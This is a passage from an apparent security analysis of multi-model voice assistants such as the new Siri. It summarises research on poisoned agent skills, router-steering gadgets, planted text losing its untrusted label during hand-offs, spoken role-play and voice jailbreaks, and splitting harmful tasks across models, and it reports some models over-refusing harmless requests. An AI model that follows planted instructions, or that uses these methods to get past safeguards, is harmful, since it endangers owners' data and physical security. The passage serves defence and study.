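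The researchers tested coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly with models from late 2025. Without guidance about the ambiguous instructions, the agents followed between 41% and 79% of them. The plainly harmful instructions succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68.3% against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. An attacker who can publish several versions of a skill would do better. When the researchers tried each of 36 harmful instructions at five places in the file, 61% of the instructions worked against GPT-5.2-Codex in at least one place, compared with a 43% success rate in single attempts. These two figures come from slightly different sets of instructions.

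Hiding the harmful step in a script also raised the attacker's success rate, from 54% to 72% for ambiguous instructions and from 54% to 63% for plainly harmful ones, often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

The researchers then tested whether an attacker gains anything by also controlling one sentence of the description. The table shows how often, on average, three of the models followed the ambiguous instructions.

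| What the model's own rules said | Instruction in the file only | Description altered as well |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the action | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| The action breaks the rules | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| The action is allowed | 43.1% | 50.1% |

The last row does not count as failure, because a model with permission should follow the instruction. In the other two rows, the altered description made the attack succeed about 18 percentage points more often. It also cancelled most of the benefit of a warning, since a model with both followed the instruction almost as often as a model with neither. The overall increase is 14.1 points in the paper's table but 10.6 in its text. The test did not measure the effect of an altered description alone, because the file always contained the instruction too.

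The markers that developers put around outside text are a poor defense against this attack. Telling a model to ignore instructions in an agent skill would make the skill useless, because the whole file consists of instructions the model is meant to follow. Tool descriptions have a milder form of this problem, since the model needs them to learn how to use the tool.

Schmotz and colleagues also asked other language models to screen the skills before use. The models approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and recognised most of the poisoned ones, but most models also rejected skills whose instructions the user's rules explicitly allowed. Such a screen could help a marketplace find skills that need a closer look, but it would block some useful ones if nobody checked its decisions.

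None of these agents was a voice assistant. Coding agents can run programs and often have access to many files, so an instruction can do more in them than in an assistant that can only call a fixed list of functions. The success rates therefore do not apply directly to Siri or Gemini. However, the planted instructions were fairly simple, and the researchers expect attackers to succeed more often if they tailor the instructions to one agent.

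### How iPhone apps offer functions to Siri

iPhone apps offer functions to Siri through App Intents, pieces of code that each define one action, such as sending a message or placing an order, and the information it needs. Apple has had App Intents for years, mainly for Siri, search, widgets and Shortcuts, a tool for automating tasks. In iOS 27, the language model behind the new Siri can choose among these actions and combine several from different apps without the user opening any of them. According to NowSecure, the app still controls which actions it offers but no longer controls when Siri uses them as part of a larger task.

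Developers can match an App Intent to an app schema, Apple's standard description for a common type of action. Apple then sets the action's risk rating and a default rule for when the user must authenticate. The standard description probably also gives a dishonest developer less room to add their own text. But NowSecure warns that authentication rules do not apply automatically to every App Intent, so a developer in a hurry could give Siri access to a function that requires a login in the app itself.

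Observer reports that Apple released an early preview on 3 November 2026 that lets developers build more actions for the new Siri. Apple plans to accept apps with these actions in the App Store from spring. Google is taking the same approach on Android with a system called AppFunctions.

Apple's own software has already failed to protect data that apps offer to Siri through App Intents. *Siri пробила защиту iPhone* ("Siri broke through the iPhone's protection"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a fault that sometimes let Siri show information from apps locked with face recognition or a passcode without first asking the user to authenticate. Apple fixed the fault in the third beta of iOS 27.3, released to developers on 30 November 2026. The article, which draws on another site, GizChina, says that Apple confirmed the fix in its developer documentation. It mentions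 no case of anyone misusing the fault.

This was an authorisation fault, not a prompt injection. Siri could interpret the request correctly and choose the right function, but the surrounding software still failed to check whether the person asking was allowed to see the answer. Nobody had to plant text or mislead the model, so training it to resist hidden instructions would not have helped. Apple could fix the fault like any other software bug.

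The fault also shows that even a well-built app can leak data. The developer may have marked the data as protected and the owner may have locked the app, but both relied on Apple to enforce the lock.

### What app review can catch

Reviewers can check anything that stays the same after approval, including an app's name. Zhang and colleagues wrote a scanner that compares names by sound. It breaks each name into phonemes, the separate sounds of speech, and calculates how much it would have to change one name to get the other. The cost of replacing phoneme *α* with phoneme *β* is

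*WC*(*α*, *β*) = 1 − (*SF*(*α*, *β*) + *SF*(*β*, *α*)) / (*F*(*α*) + *F*(*β*))

Here *F* counts how often a phoneme appears in a list of words that have two accepted pronunciations, and *SF* counts how often one phoneme replaces the other. Replacing a sound with one that English speakers often swap for it adds little to the distance between two names, so names that differ only in such sounds have a small total distance.

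The researchers ran the scanner on 19,670 Alexa skills and flagged names that differed by no more than 1 on its scale. This limit was cautious, since the names Alexa had confused in their tests differed by 1.8 or more on average. Even so, 4,718 skills, or 24%, had a name too close to another skill's. Many of these names were identical, which Amazon could have prevented with a simple rule. Excluding those left 2,630 skills. Most were probably harmless, so a store would still need people to review them, but the scanner would reduce the number they had to check.

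A store can also confirm that a developer using the name Samsung works for Samsung, and can look for suspicious instructions in app descriptions. The second check is harder because a reviewer who reads an instruction to back up files to a server may not know who owns the server or whether the user has agreed to the backup.

Reviewers can check little of the behaviour that depends on a server. An Alexa skill could change almost completely after approval, because all its replies came from the developer's server. Apple can inspect more of an iPhone app, because the developer defines App Intents in the app's code. Changing what a function does on the phone should therefore normally require a new version, which Apple can review again.

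However, the information a function returns can still come from the developer's server. A weather app might return ordinary forecasts while Apple reviews it, then add an instruction to the forecasts months later. Siri would receive the new text as the result of an approved function in an unchanged app. Repeated tests after approval could catch an app that sends such text to everyone, but probably not one that sends it only to a few chosen users.

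## How requests are passed between models

In a multi-model assistant, one model may read an outsider's text and another may act on it. When one model passes a request to another, it can also pass along a sentence an attacker planted in the text and the owner's private information. How far these spread depends on who picks the model and how much context the assistant sends with the request.

### Three designs

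In the simplest design, the user chooses the model by saying "ask ChatGPT" or picking it from a menu, and the assistant passes the request on. The model receives the question and anything the user attached. It can explain how to stop a leaking tap, but it cannot open the door for the plumber because it normally has no access to the household's apps.

A router chooses a model for the owner by estimating which one suits the request, then sends the request there. The plumber request involves reading a message, making a judgement and possibly opening a lock, so a good router would pick one of the two larger models. That model then needs the owner's words, the recent conversation and the list of tools.

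In the third design, a main model handles the conversation with the user and delegates part of the task to a helper. OpenAI's mixed design works this way, with one model talking to the user and another doing the reasoning. So did the Gemini assistants that Nassi and colleagues attacked, in which a central model planned the work and specialised agents carried it out. The main model receives the helper's result before the user does and can check it.

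| Design | Who sees the context | Who may call tools | Who checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user names the model | The named model sees the request and any attachments | Normally only the assistant's own model | The user |
| A router chooses | The router sees the request, and the chosen model sees whatever the task needs | The chosen model | Nobody, unless the developer adds a check |
| A main model delegates | The main model sees everything, and the helper sees what the main model sends | The main model, and sometimes the helper | The main model, if its developer built it to |

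A product can use more than one of these designs. Siri uses at least two.

### What Siri does now

Siri AI, the new version of Siri, runs on Apple's own models. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it built them with the technologies behind Google's Gemini. Some run on the device and others on servers with Apple's chips. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia processors in Google's data centres and handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve several tools. The plumber request would probably go to this model. The user does not choose between the models, so this is a form of routing, but only among Apple's own models.

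Apple says that only software it has approved can run on these servers, that they keep no personal data, and that neither Apple nor anyone else can access the data while the servers process it. News coverage often shortens the arrangement to "Gemini powers Siri", which could mislead readers into thinking that Google receives the requests. An iPhone will refuse to trust a server running any other software, and Apple publishes the approved software so that outsiders can inspect it. When Apple announced the arrangement, it said that the servers in Google's data centres would get the full set of protections only gradually over the summer. These protections are meant to keep the people who run the servers from seeing the data, but they don't prevent prompt injection, because the model still has to read the plumber's message.

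Apple says that Siri reaches apps through an "App Toolbox" and finds personal content through a search index, and that both work entirely on the device. So even when a remote model chooses an action, the device has to carry it out.

ChatGPT is the only outside model that Siri currently offers, and Apple has changed how requests reach it. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated December 2025, describes the older method. Siri first checked whether the user had asked for ChatGPT by name. If not, it estimated whether ChatGPT "might have useful results" and, if so, asked permission to send the request. Users could turn off the permission prompt, and Siri then sent requests to another company based on its estimate alone.

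According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, Siri AI users have to ask for ChatGPT explicitly and cannot turn off confirmation, though people who still use the older Siri can turn it off. For requests handed to OpenAI, Apple has in effect moved from the router design to the one in which the user names the model.

The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says OpenAI sees the need to name ChatGPT as friction that has lost it subscribers. But this friction helps security, because a stranger's message cannot send the household's data to OpenAI unless it also gets Siri to treat the stranger's words as a request from the owner.

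Siri also keeps the two conversations separate. Mendes, in *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*, found that ChatGPT cannot see what the user previously said to Siri, and that Siri cannot see ChatGPT's part. He calls this a limitation, and it is one for users in the middle of a long task, but it also prevents an instruction planted in one conversation from reaching the other model through the conversation history.

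Software may be able to redirect a request even after the user has chosen a model. In *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*, Biswas selected ChatGPT and asked who it was, and ChatGPT answered. When she then asked "Is it the Siri app?", the conversation moved back to Siri, although she had not asked to switch. Biswas liked how fluid this felt. When a user selects ChatGPT, the words in the typing field change from "Ask Siri" to "Ask ChatGPT", but someone talking to a phone from across the room would not see them. Mendes and Biswas were both using beta software, and Apple may have changed this behaviour since.

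### What a developer found in Apple's software

Apple has built a Siri feature called Extensions but does not offer it. In March 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* relayed a Bloomberg report that the feature would let Siri send questions to any installed chatbot app that supported it. Apple did not mention Extensions at its developer conference in June, but The Next Web reports that the iOS 27 beta contained it, including a settings panel and a section of the App Store, and that Apple had switched both off from its servers.

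*Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026) describes two private interfaces in the new software, which a developer known as pdfu demonstrated in September.

A hidden feature lets Siri pass requests to other AI models. In a demonstration, Anthropic's Claude appeared in the same menu as ChatGPT, and pdfu asked it to create a reminder. Claude interpreted the request and returned it to Siri, which created the reminder. Claude also made a CSV file, a simple kind of table, without handing the task back, because Siri cannot make such files. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) says Siri created the reminder itself for privacy reasons, because that step required access to a system app.

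The other interface replaces Apple's server model altogether. In pdfu's demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 received the instructions that Apple gives Siri's planner, along with definitions of the available tools, and could trigger actions on the device. The results returned to the model could include personal data. Siri then presented the answer in its own window and voice. The demonstration shows that the interface will accept another company's model. It doesn't imply a partnership between Apple and OpenAI, and TechSpot notes that Apple has not confirmed a "tie-up" over GPT-5.6.

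The two interfaces would expose very different amounts of information. An extension like the one for Claude receives a request and returns a result. A replacement for the server model would receive everything Siri's planner receives, at every step of the task. In the plumber example, GPT-5.6 would get the plumber's message and decide whether to send a command to the lock. If Apple offered this as a setting, the owner might choose the model once and never name it in a request again.

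Apple may never release either interface, and it could add restrictions if it does. Apple and European regulators disagree about whether rivals should have this kind of access.

### Fooling the router

Many routers exist to save money. They send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Suppose that *s*(*q*) is the router's estimate of the chance that the expensive model would give a better answer to request *q*. The router picks the expensive model when

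*s*(*q*) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that the developer has set. The router is itself a small model that has learned from examples, so an attacker can search for input that misleads it.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, did this with short strings of tokens that they call confounder gadgets. The attacker looks for a string *g* such that

*s*(*g* + *q*) ≥ *τ*

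for whatever request *q* it accompanies. Like the text triggers described earlier, a gadget does not depend on the request, so the attacker can prepare it once and keep using it. The researchers succeeded against a variety of open-source and commercial routers, both with access to a router's internals and without. The gadgets did not reduce the quality of the answers, so nobody reading the answers would have had a reason to suspect anything.

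One obvious defence is to reject gibberish. Developers can measure how surprising a text of *n* tokens is to a language model by calculating its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × sum of log *P*(each token | the tokens before it) )

Ordinary sentences have lower perplexity than random strings. Shafran and colleagues found gadgets that had low perplexity and still worked, so a perplexity filter would not reliably stop them.

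Adding a gadget to a request sends it to the more expensive model, so the main victim is whoever pays for that model. Suppose a request costs 1 unit on the cheap model and 10 units on the expensive one, which normally handles a fifth of requests. The average cost per request is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 units. If every request carried a gadget, the average would be 10 units, about 3.6 times as much.

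*RerouteGuard* (2026), which also proposes a defence, describes two other aims. An attacker can push a difficult request towards a weak model, so that the user gets a poor answer, or push a harmful request towards a cheaper model with weaker safeguards. Because models differ in what they refuse, the second attack can jailbreak a service without defeating its best-protected model.

A household assistant's router normally receives text from users, who write the requests, but not from outsiders such as the plumber. In the example assistant, the router chooses a model based on the owner's words, before any model has read the plumber's message. But some assistants might route again after each step, for instance to bring in a larger model when a task turns out to be hard. The router would then score text that includes the plumber's message, so he could influence which model reads it next. Developers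 can avoid this by routing once, based only on the owner's words, but this sometimes leaves a hard task with a small model.

An attacker speaking near the microphone also needs the speech recogniser to transcribe the gadget accurately. It is unlikely to do so if the gadget is a string of symbols and code fragments. It might if the gadget has low perplexity, because the text is then closer to something a person could say.

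Sending a request to the stronger model can also put the owner at risk. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was among the most capable models and the easiest to hijack with a spoken command. An attacker who could choose the model might well prefer the one that follows instructions best.

### How outside text loses its warning

The markers that developers put around outside text are an imperfect defence even with one model, and a hand-off can remove them. The plumber's message could falsely claim that the owner has agreed to leave the door unlocked all afternoon.

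1. One of the assistant's models fetches the message, which arrives inside markers.
2. The model writes a summary: the plumber is at the door, and the owner has agreed to leave it unlocked all afternoon.
3. The assistant hands the task to the competitor's model and includes the summary as background. The markers were around the original message, and the summary is new text, so it has none.
4. The competitor's model takes the summary as established fact and calls the lock.

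The mistake happened between the two models, when the software passed on the text without any record of where it came from. The first model's summary of the message was careless but fair, and the second model's decision to unlock followed from that summary.

The usual remedy in computer security is to track where information comes from and let every new piece of text inherit the worst label among its sources. If *u* is 1 for untrusted text and 0 for trusted text, then anything a model writes after reading inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ has the label

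*u*(output) = max( *u*(*x*₁), …, *u*(*x*ₙ) )

The summary would then count as untrusted, however sensible it looked. Ordinary software has to keep these labels separately from the text, because a model can drop or rewrite anything it reads. Once a model has read a single message from outside, everything it writes counts as untrusted, even an accurate repetition of the owner's request. The assistant therefore has to store the owner's original words and pass them unchanged to the next model.

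Separating models does not by itself stop an attacker's text from passing between them. In the invitation attacks on Gemini, the title that the attacker gave the calendar invitation reached the central model inside the calendar agent's report. Google controlled both the agent and the central model, so it could have attached a label that both would recognize. When the models belong to different companies, the companies also have to agree on what the labels mean and trust each other to preserve them.

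The text a model sends back to Siri can also be dangerous. When Claude returned the request for a reminder in pdfu's demonstration, Siri carried it out. Siri has to accept some requests of this kind, or the extension would be of little use. But if Claude had just read a web page containing planted text, the request it returned might have been the attacker's. Because the request would have come from a model the owner had chosen, it would have looked more trustworthy than it was. This would be a two-step version of David C's confused deputy, in which the attacker misleads Claude, which has few privileges on the phone, and Claude's output misleads Siri, which has many. Neither Nicolas nor TechSpot describes anyone trying this.

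Siri's software could compare a returned request with what the owner said. If the owner asked for a reminder and the helper returns a request to open the door, the mismatch is easy to detect. The comparison would be less useful against data poisoning, where only the details are wrong. For example, a reminder to pay the plumber could come back with somebody else's bank details.

A hand-off can also happen between one conversation and a later one. According to MacRumors, iOS 27.2, released on 26 October 2026, lets Siri recall what it told the user in past conversations. An answer based on a planted message could return weeks later as something Siri said. Unless the software stores the label with the conversation, nothing will show that the claim came from a stranger.

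### Private information sent to another company

Some hand-offs do harm without any attacker. The owner may simply not know which company is about to receive the request.

According to Apple's terms for the ChatGPT extension, OpenAI receives the request, any attachments, and details such as the time zone, country, language and device type. Apple hides the phone's IP address but passes on a general location. This is far less than the whole mailbox, but an attachment can contain a lot about other people. For example, an owner who asks ChatGPT whether a plumber's attached quote is reasonable may also be sending the plumber's name, address and bank details.

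How OpenAI may handle the data depends on whether the user has signed in to a ChatGPT account. If the user has not signed in, Apple's terms say that OpenAI must use the request only to answer it, must not store it unless the law requires it to, and must not train models on it. If the user has signed in, OpenAI's own policies and the account's settings apply, and OpenAI may log the request and use it for training. The person who made this choice during set-up may have forgotten it.

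Users may also struggle to find out afterwards what they sent. OpenAI says that people who connect an account can save requests to their ChatGPT history. Biswas signed in, but the questions she asked through the Siri app did not appear there, possibly because of a fault in the beta. OpenAI may still have had a copy, since a history page shows only what the company chooses to display.

Apple provides a better record. Users can turn on and export a report that lists the requests Apple processed on its servers and those sent to extensions. This would help someone investigate a suspected leak, but only if they had turned it on beforehand. It does not help a user who cannot touch the device and wants to know who is listening at that moment.

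A spoken assistant could use different voices to show which model is answering. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reports a plan for outside models to answer in a different voice from Siri's. That would make it much clearer whose answer the owner was hearing. But in pdfu's demonstration with the replacement server model, Siri's own voice read out answers that GPT-5.6 had produced, so the owner would have heard no difference. A different voice would also come too late to protect the request, because the other company has already received it by the time its model answers, so a useful warning has to come before the data is sent.

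### Counting the paths

The example assistant's five sources of untrusted content and twelve actions give 60 paths with one model and 180 with three, as long as each request stays with a single model. Each of the three models can also pass a request to either of the other two, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 possible hand-offs, counting each direction separately. A message read by one model can then cause an action by another, which adds 5 × 6 × 12 = 360 paths with a single hand-off. The total is 540 paths, nine times as many as with one model.

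Nobody should conclude that the household is now nine times, or even three times, as likely to be attacked successfully. A given request normally follows one path. If the router sends a share *w*ᵢ of the requests to model *i*, and a planted instruction fools that model with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that a single attempt works is

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

This is an average, so it can't be higher than the figure for the weakest model. If three models share requests equally and fall for a certain trick 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, the attacker succeeds in 20% of attempts, the same as if the household had only the middle model. Adding models that are harder to fool could lower the risk. But an attacker who can steer the router can target the weakest model and succeed 30% of the time.

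An attacker gains more from extra attempts than from reaching extra models. If the attacker sends one message to each of three models, with success rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 49.6%. Sending all three messages to the 20% model gives 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which somewhat overstates the attacker's chance against a single model, because a trick that has failed against a model once will often fail against it again but might still work on a different one.

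These figures also leave out any safeguards between the models and the lock. Suppose every tool call must pass one check, written in ordinary software, that wrongly lets through 1% of the attacker's calls. A single attempt against the household's three models then succeeds 0.2% of the time. If the owner added a fourth model that the trick worked on every time, and the attacker could always reach it, the figure would rise only to 1%. The developers would still have one piece of software to test and repair, and any improvement to it would apply to all 540 paths.

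That holds only if all the models share the same check and the check is independent of them. An attacker can get around it if one company's model can reach the lock by a different route, or if the check relies on a model's own explanation of why the door should open. Gemini's confirmations failed partly for this reason, because planted text had shaped the question the user seemed to be answering. Apple's design has an advantage here because the phone carries out the actions wherever the model runs. In pdfu's second demonstration, the actions still went through Siri's tools after GPT-5.6 had taken over the planning. That does not show that Apple's confirmations for risky actions were still working, which is the first thing to test if Apple ever opens that interface.

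A check on actions also misses harm that involves no action. It would not have stopped Gemini from announcing a message that nobody had sent. It would also miss a hand-off that gives private data to another company, unless the developer counts the hand-off as an action. In the example, two of the assistant's models come from the same company and the third from a competitor, so four of the six hand-offs cross between companies. Two of those send the household's information to the competitor and should get the same check as sending an email. The other two bring back the competitor's text, which the assistant should treat as untrusted.

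New apps may add paths faster than new models do. A fourth model would add 60 direct paths to the original 180. A single new app with one more source of text and three more actions would add 90, for a total of 270 (6 sources × 15 actions × 3 models). Apple is preparing for many such apps with its November preview for developers. ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026) reports that developers will also be able to write "skills" that teach Siri to combine several actions into one task. One check can cover all of these as well, but it has to be applied to the combination of actions, because reading a calendar and sending a message may each be harmless but together can send the owner's appointments to a stranger.

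## Unequal safeguards across models and voices

When an assistant passes a request to another company's model, that company's safeguards apply instead. Someone who asks the example assistant for help with something harmful may get a refusal from one of its models and an answer from another. A single model may also refuse a spoken request but answer it when the speaker turns it into a story or says it in a different voice. The speaker is the attacker in these jailbreaks, whereas in auditory prompt injection an outsider hides an instruction from the assistant's owner.

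### The same request, spoken differently

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, took 100 harmful requests from a public test set and had a speech generator read them to ten open audio-language models in one neutral voice. They also disguised the requests in five ways. For three, a language model rewrote the words. For the other two, they made 20 versions of each recording and counted the attack as successful if any version got a harmful answer. The table shows the average attack success rate across the ten models.

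| How the model heard the request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Spoken plainly | 7.1% |
| Placed among unrelated harmless tasks | 16.5% |
| With a typical text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% |
| In up to 20 edited recordings (speed, pitch, noise and so on) | 22.3% |
| As part of a role-play | 37.6% |
| In up to 20 voices, accents and languages | 45.8% |

The last figure is the highest partly because the attacker had 20 chances. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 3% per attempt would be enough to reach 45.8%. The variations between recordings did matter, because the researchers set the models to pick the most probable token at every step, so identical recordings should have produced identical answers.

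Some of the effect may come from language instead of voice. The researchers varied the speaker's accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, but they also translated most of the requests, leaving only 283 of the 2,000 recordings in English. A model may have had less safety training in Korean, for example, than in English. The edited recordings are a better test of sound alone because they kept the same English words, and with them the success rate still rose from 7.1% to 22.3%.

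One person speaking to an assistant can't easily produce 20 voices, although they could play recordings from a phone. A role-play needs no equipment and only one attempt. Preparing and running one took about 12 seconds per request on the researchers' computers, compared with 75 seconds for the 20 voices. Feng and colleagues consider role-play the more practical threat for that reason.

### What tone of voice adds

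In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and one open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Both closed models are several generations old, so the results are better evidence of how speech affects safeguards than of how today's products behave.

The researchers took a published text jailbreak that hides a request in nested stories. They used a speech generator to read it aloud in a neutral voice and in five styles drawn from persuasion research, such as firm and commanding or warm and playful. These are the average success rates over three sets of harmful requests.

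| Model | Typed | Neutral voice | Range of the five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 42% | 48% | 54% to 57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 87% | 85% to 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 90% | 61% | 74% to 77% |

Yu and colleagues say that attacks succeed 10 to 20 percentage points more often with a persuasive style than with a neutral voice, but their averages support this only for Qwen. The increase was 5 to 9 points for GPT-4o, and Gemini's rate changed by less than 3 points in either direction. The paper's headline success rate of 98.26%, for Gemini, comes from a different attack that refined each request over 30 rounds. That attack already succeeded 89.6% of the time with an ordinary voice.

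Tone made almost no difference when there was no story around the request. An urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. In a set of 300 requests, that is about two extra answers from GPT-4o and four from Gemini. The story accounted for most of the success, which fits what Feng and colleagues found with role-play.

Qwen refused in only 13.1% of the cases where spoken attacks on it failed. In the rest, it mostly stopped too early or repeated the same sentences. The lower success rate of spoken attacks on Qwen therefore doesn't mean that its safeguards worked better. A later version that handles speech better might also comply more often.

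### Models that fail in different places

The ten models averaged in the study by Feng and colleagues differed widely. With all six ways of presenting a request combined, the success rate ranged from 5.3% for the most resistant model to 54.0% for the least resistant. The figures below are for five of the models, without any added defence.

| Model | Plain speech | Role-play | Up to 20 voices | Harmless requests refused |
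|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1% | 9% | 12% | 56% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2% | 20% | 53% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 45% | 24% | 25% |
| Voxtral Small | 19% | 86% | 66% | 1% |

Each figure comes from 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but most of the differences here are far larger. Audio Flamingo 3 answered more of the plain requests than any other model and fewer of the role-played ones. Qwen3-Omni refused every plain request but answered nearly half of them when they were presented as role-play. A company that tested both models only with plain requests would choose Qwen3-Omni, even though it is the less safe choice for a household where someone might try role-play.

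MOSS-Audio-4B looks safe mainly because it refuses so much, including more than half of the harmless requests. Voxtral Small refuses too few harmful requests, but it was also the commercial agent that best resisted AudioHijack's doctored recordings, which attackers had prepared on other models. A model that is relatively hard to hijack with such a recording can therefore still comply when a user asks for something harmful.

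Commercial models differ as well, at least with typed questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, put the same 50 dangerous biology questions to seven of them. GPT-5 gave the correct answer 1.3% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.7% and o3-mini 77.7%. The researchers kept only questions that Anthropic's Claude models refused, which makes those models look more cautious than they would on a neutral set. But GPT-5 and o3-mini both come from OpenAI, so two models from the same company may not have similar safeguards.

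### The price of a stricter assistant

Feng and colleagues also tested two defences. VoiceShield is a separate classifier that checks each recording and can block it before the main model responds. The other defence, a defensive prompt, is a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. To check for side effects, the researchers measured the benign refusal rate, which is the share of 100 harmless requests that the assistant wrongly refused.

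| Defence | Average attack success rate | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 6.4% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield cut the success rate of text jailbreaks read aloud from 17.6% to 0.4% and more than halved that of role-play. Against the 20 voices, it barely lowered the rate, from 45.8% to 44.1%. The defensive prompt lowered it to 9.8%.

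VoiceShield added 1.7 percentage points to the benign refusal rate for every point it took off the attack success rate. The prompt added 1.6, so the trade-off is about the same. The prompt is stricter, refusing more attacks and more harmless requests. A family would probably notice fewer wrong refusals than the table suggests, because the harmless requests in the test could involve drugs, violence or fraud, and requests such as setting a timer should rarely be refused.

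Giving every model in an assistant the same defensive prompt is unlikely to even out their safeguards, because its effects vary by model. On Voxtral Small, the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 54.0% to 17.2% but raised the benign refusal rate from 1% to 51%. It also raised the success rate of one attack, which places requests among harmless tasks, from 39% to 50%. On MiDashengLM, the attack success rate fell from 32.0% to 10.7%, and the benign refusal rate rose only from 5% to 14%. The assistant's maker would have to adjust the prompt for each model and test it again whenever a supplier changed the model.

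The researchers played all the harmless requests in the same neutral voice, so they could not tell whether an assistant wrongly refuses people with some accents more often than others. But the results for harmful requests give reason to suspect that accent can affect refusals.

### From one model to three

Suppose that the example assistant's three models comply with a certain kind of harmful request 2%, 5% and 20% of the time, and that the router sends them 60%, 30% and 10% of all requests. The average success rate is

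0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%

A developer who tested the finished assistant with a typical mix of requests would get this figure. The third model receives only a tenth of the requests but accounts for 2.0 of the 4.7 percentage points.

An attacker who can name the third model, or mislead the router into choosing it, succeeds 20% of the time.

The attacker could also try all three models in turn. How much this helps depends on whether the models fail on the same requests. If every request that fools either of the first two also fools the third, the success rate stays at 20%. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one model complies is

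1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80) = 25.5%

The figure could be at most 27%, and only if no request succeeded against more than one model. An attacker who chooses the weakest model therefore gains about 15 percentage points over the average, and trying the other two adds at most 7 more.

An assistant's maker would therefore gain more from fixing or removing its weakest model than from advertising the safety of its best. If the developers made the best model perfect, the average would fall to 3.5%, but an attacker who chooses the model would still succeed 20% of the time. If they improved the worst model from 20% to 5%, the average would fall to 3.2% and that attacker's success rate to 5%.

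Overlap matters more when the models are equally weak. If three models each have a 20% chance of failing, the attacker's chance of success ranges from 20% if they all fail on the same requests to the 48.8% calculated earlier if they fail independently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on which figure is closer to the truth. They gave 150 small language models the same safety training and sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times per prompt. They then calculated the correlation between the prompts' success rates for pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked best against both.

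Two models that shared their initial training had a correlation of 0.984. When the initial training used the same data but a different random starting point and order, the correlation fell to 0.811. Using different data as well lowered it only slightly, to 0.779. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on a model trained on different data.

That is a lot of overlap, so the attacker's gain from trying several models is probably well below the independent figure. But all these models had about a billion parameters and the same basic design. Models from competing companies differ in more ways, including their safety training, so they may share fewer weaknesses.

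Models with high overlap can still differ in which jailbreak works best. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates, each of which attackers can combine with many requests. Among pairs of models that differed only in the random start of their initial training, just 27% shared the same best template. An attacker who knows only one template may therefore still benefit from a choice of models, and a developer who tests one version of a model can't assume that the next will have the same weaknesses.

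### Tasks that no model sees whole

Attackers can get some harmful tasks past safeguards by splitting them between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to a strong model that would refuse the task and a weak one that would agree but lacks the skill. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless part to the strong model and the easy, harmful part to the weak one. Neither model has to break its own rules, so the attacker needs no jailbreak.

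In one test, researchers tried to produce 300 computer programs that each worked properly but contained a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus never produced one by itself. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, even when it did the task in two steps. When Claude wrote a sound program and Llama added the flaw, the success rate was 42.7%. The gain was smaller with some other models. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, succeeded 25.3% of the time alone and 31.3% with Claude's help. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge the programs, but any errors it made would have to be very large to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

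Some tasks are harder to split up this way. For 130 hacking tasks, the weak model instead wrote related harmless problems, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. With help from Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5%. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on at most 1.5% of the tasks.

Brown and colleagues tried the same approach on newer models with their 50 biology questions. GPT-5's success rate rose from 1.3% to 45.3% when a weak model broke each question into harmless-looking parts and assembled the answers. After the researchers trained the weak model to do this better, it reached 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, however, so the weak model could get some right by guessing. The researchers therefore define the help an attacker gets as

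uplift = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

where *r*(attack) is the success rate of the combination and *r*(weak) is that of the weak model alone. Because the weak model's guesses already give it some correct answers, the uplift is smaller than the difference between 1.3% and 50.6%.

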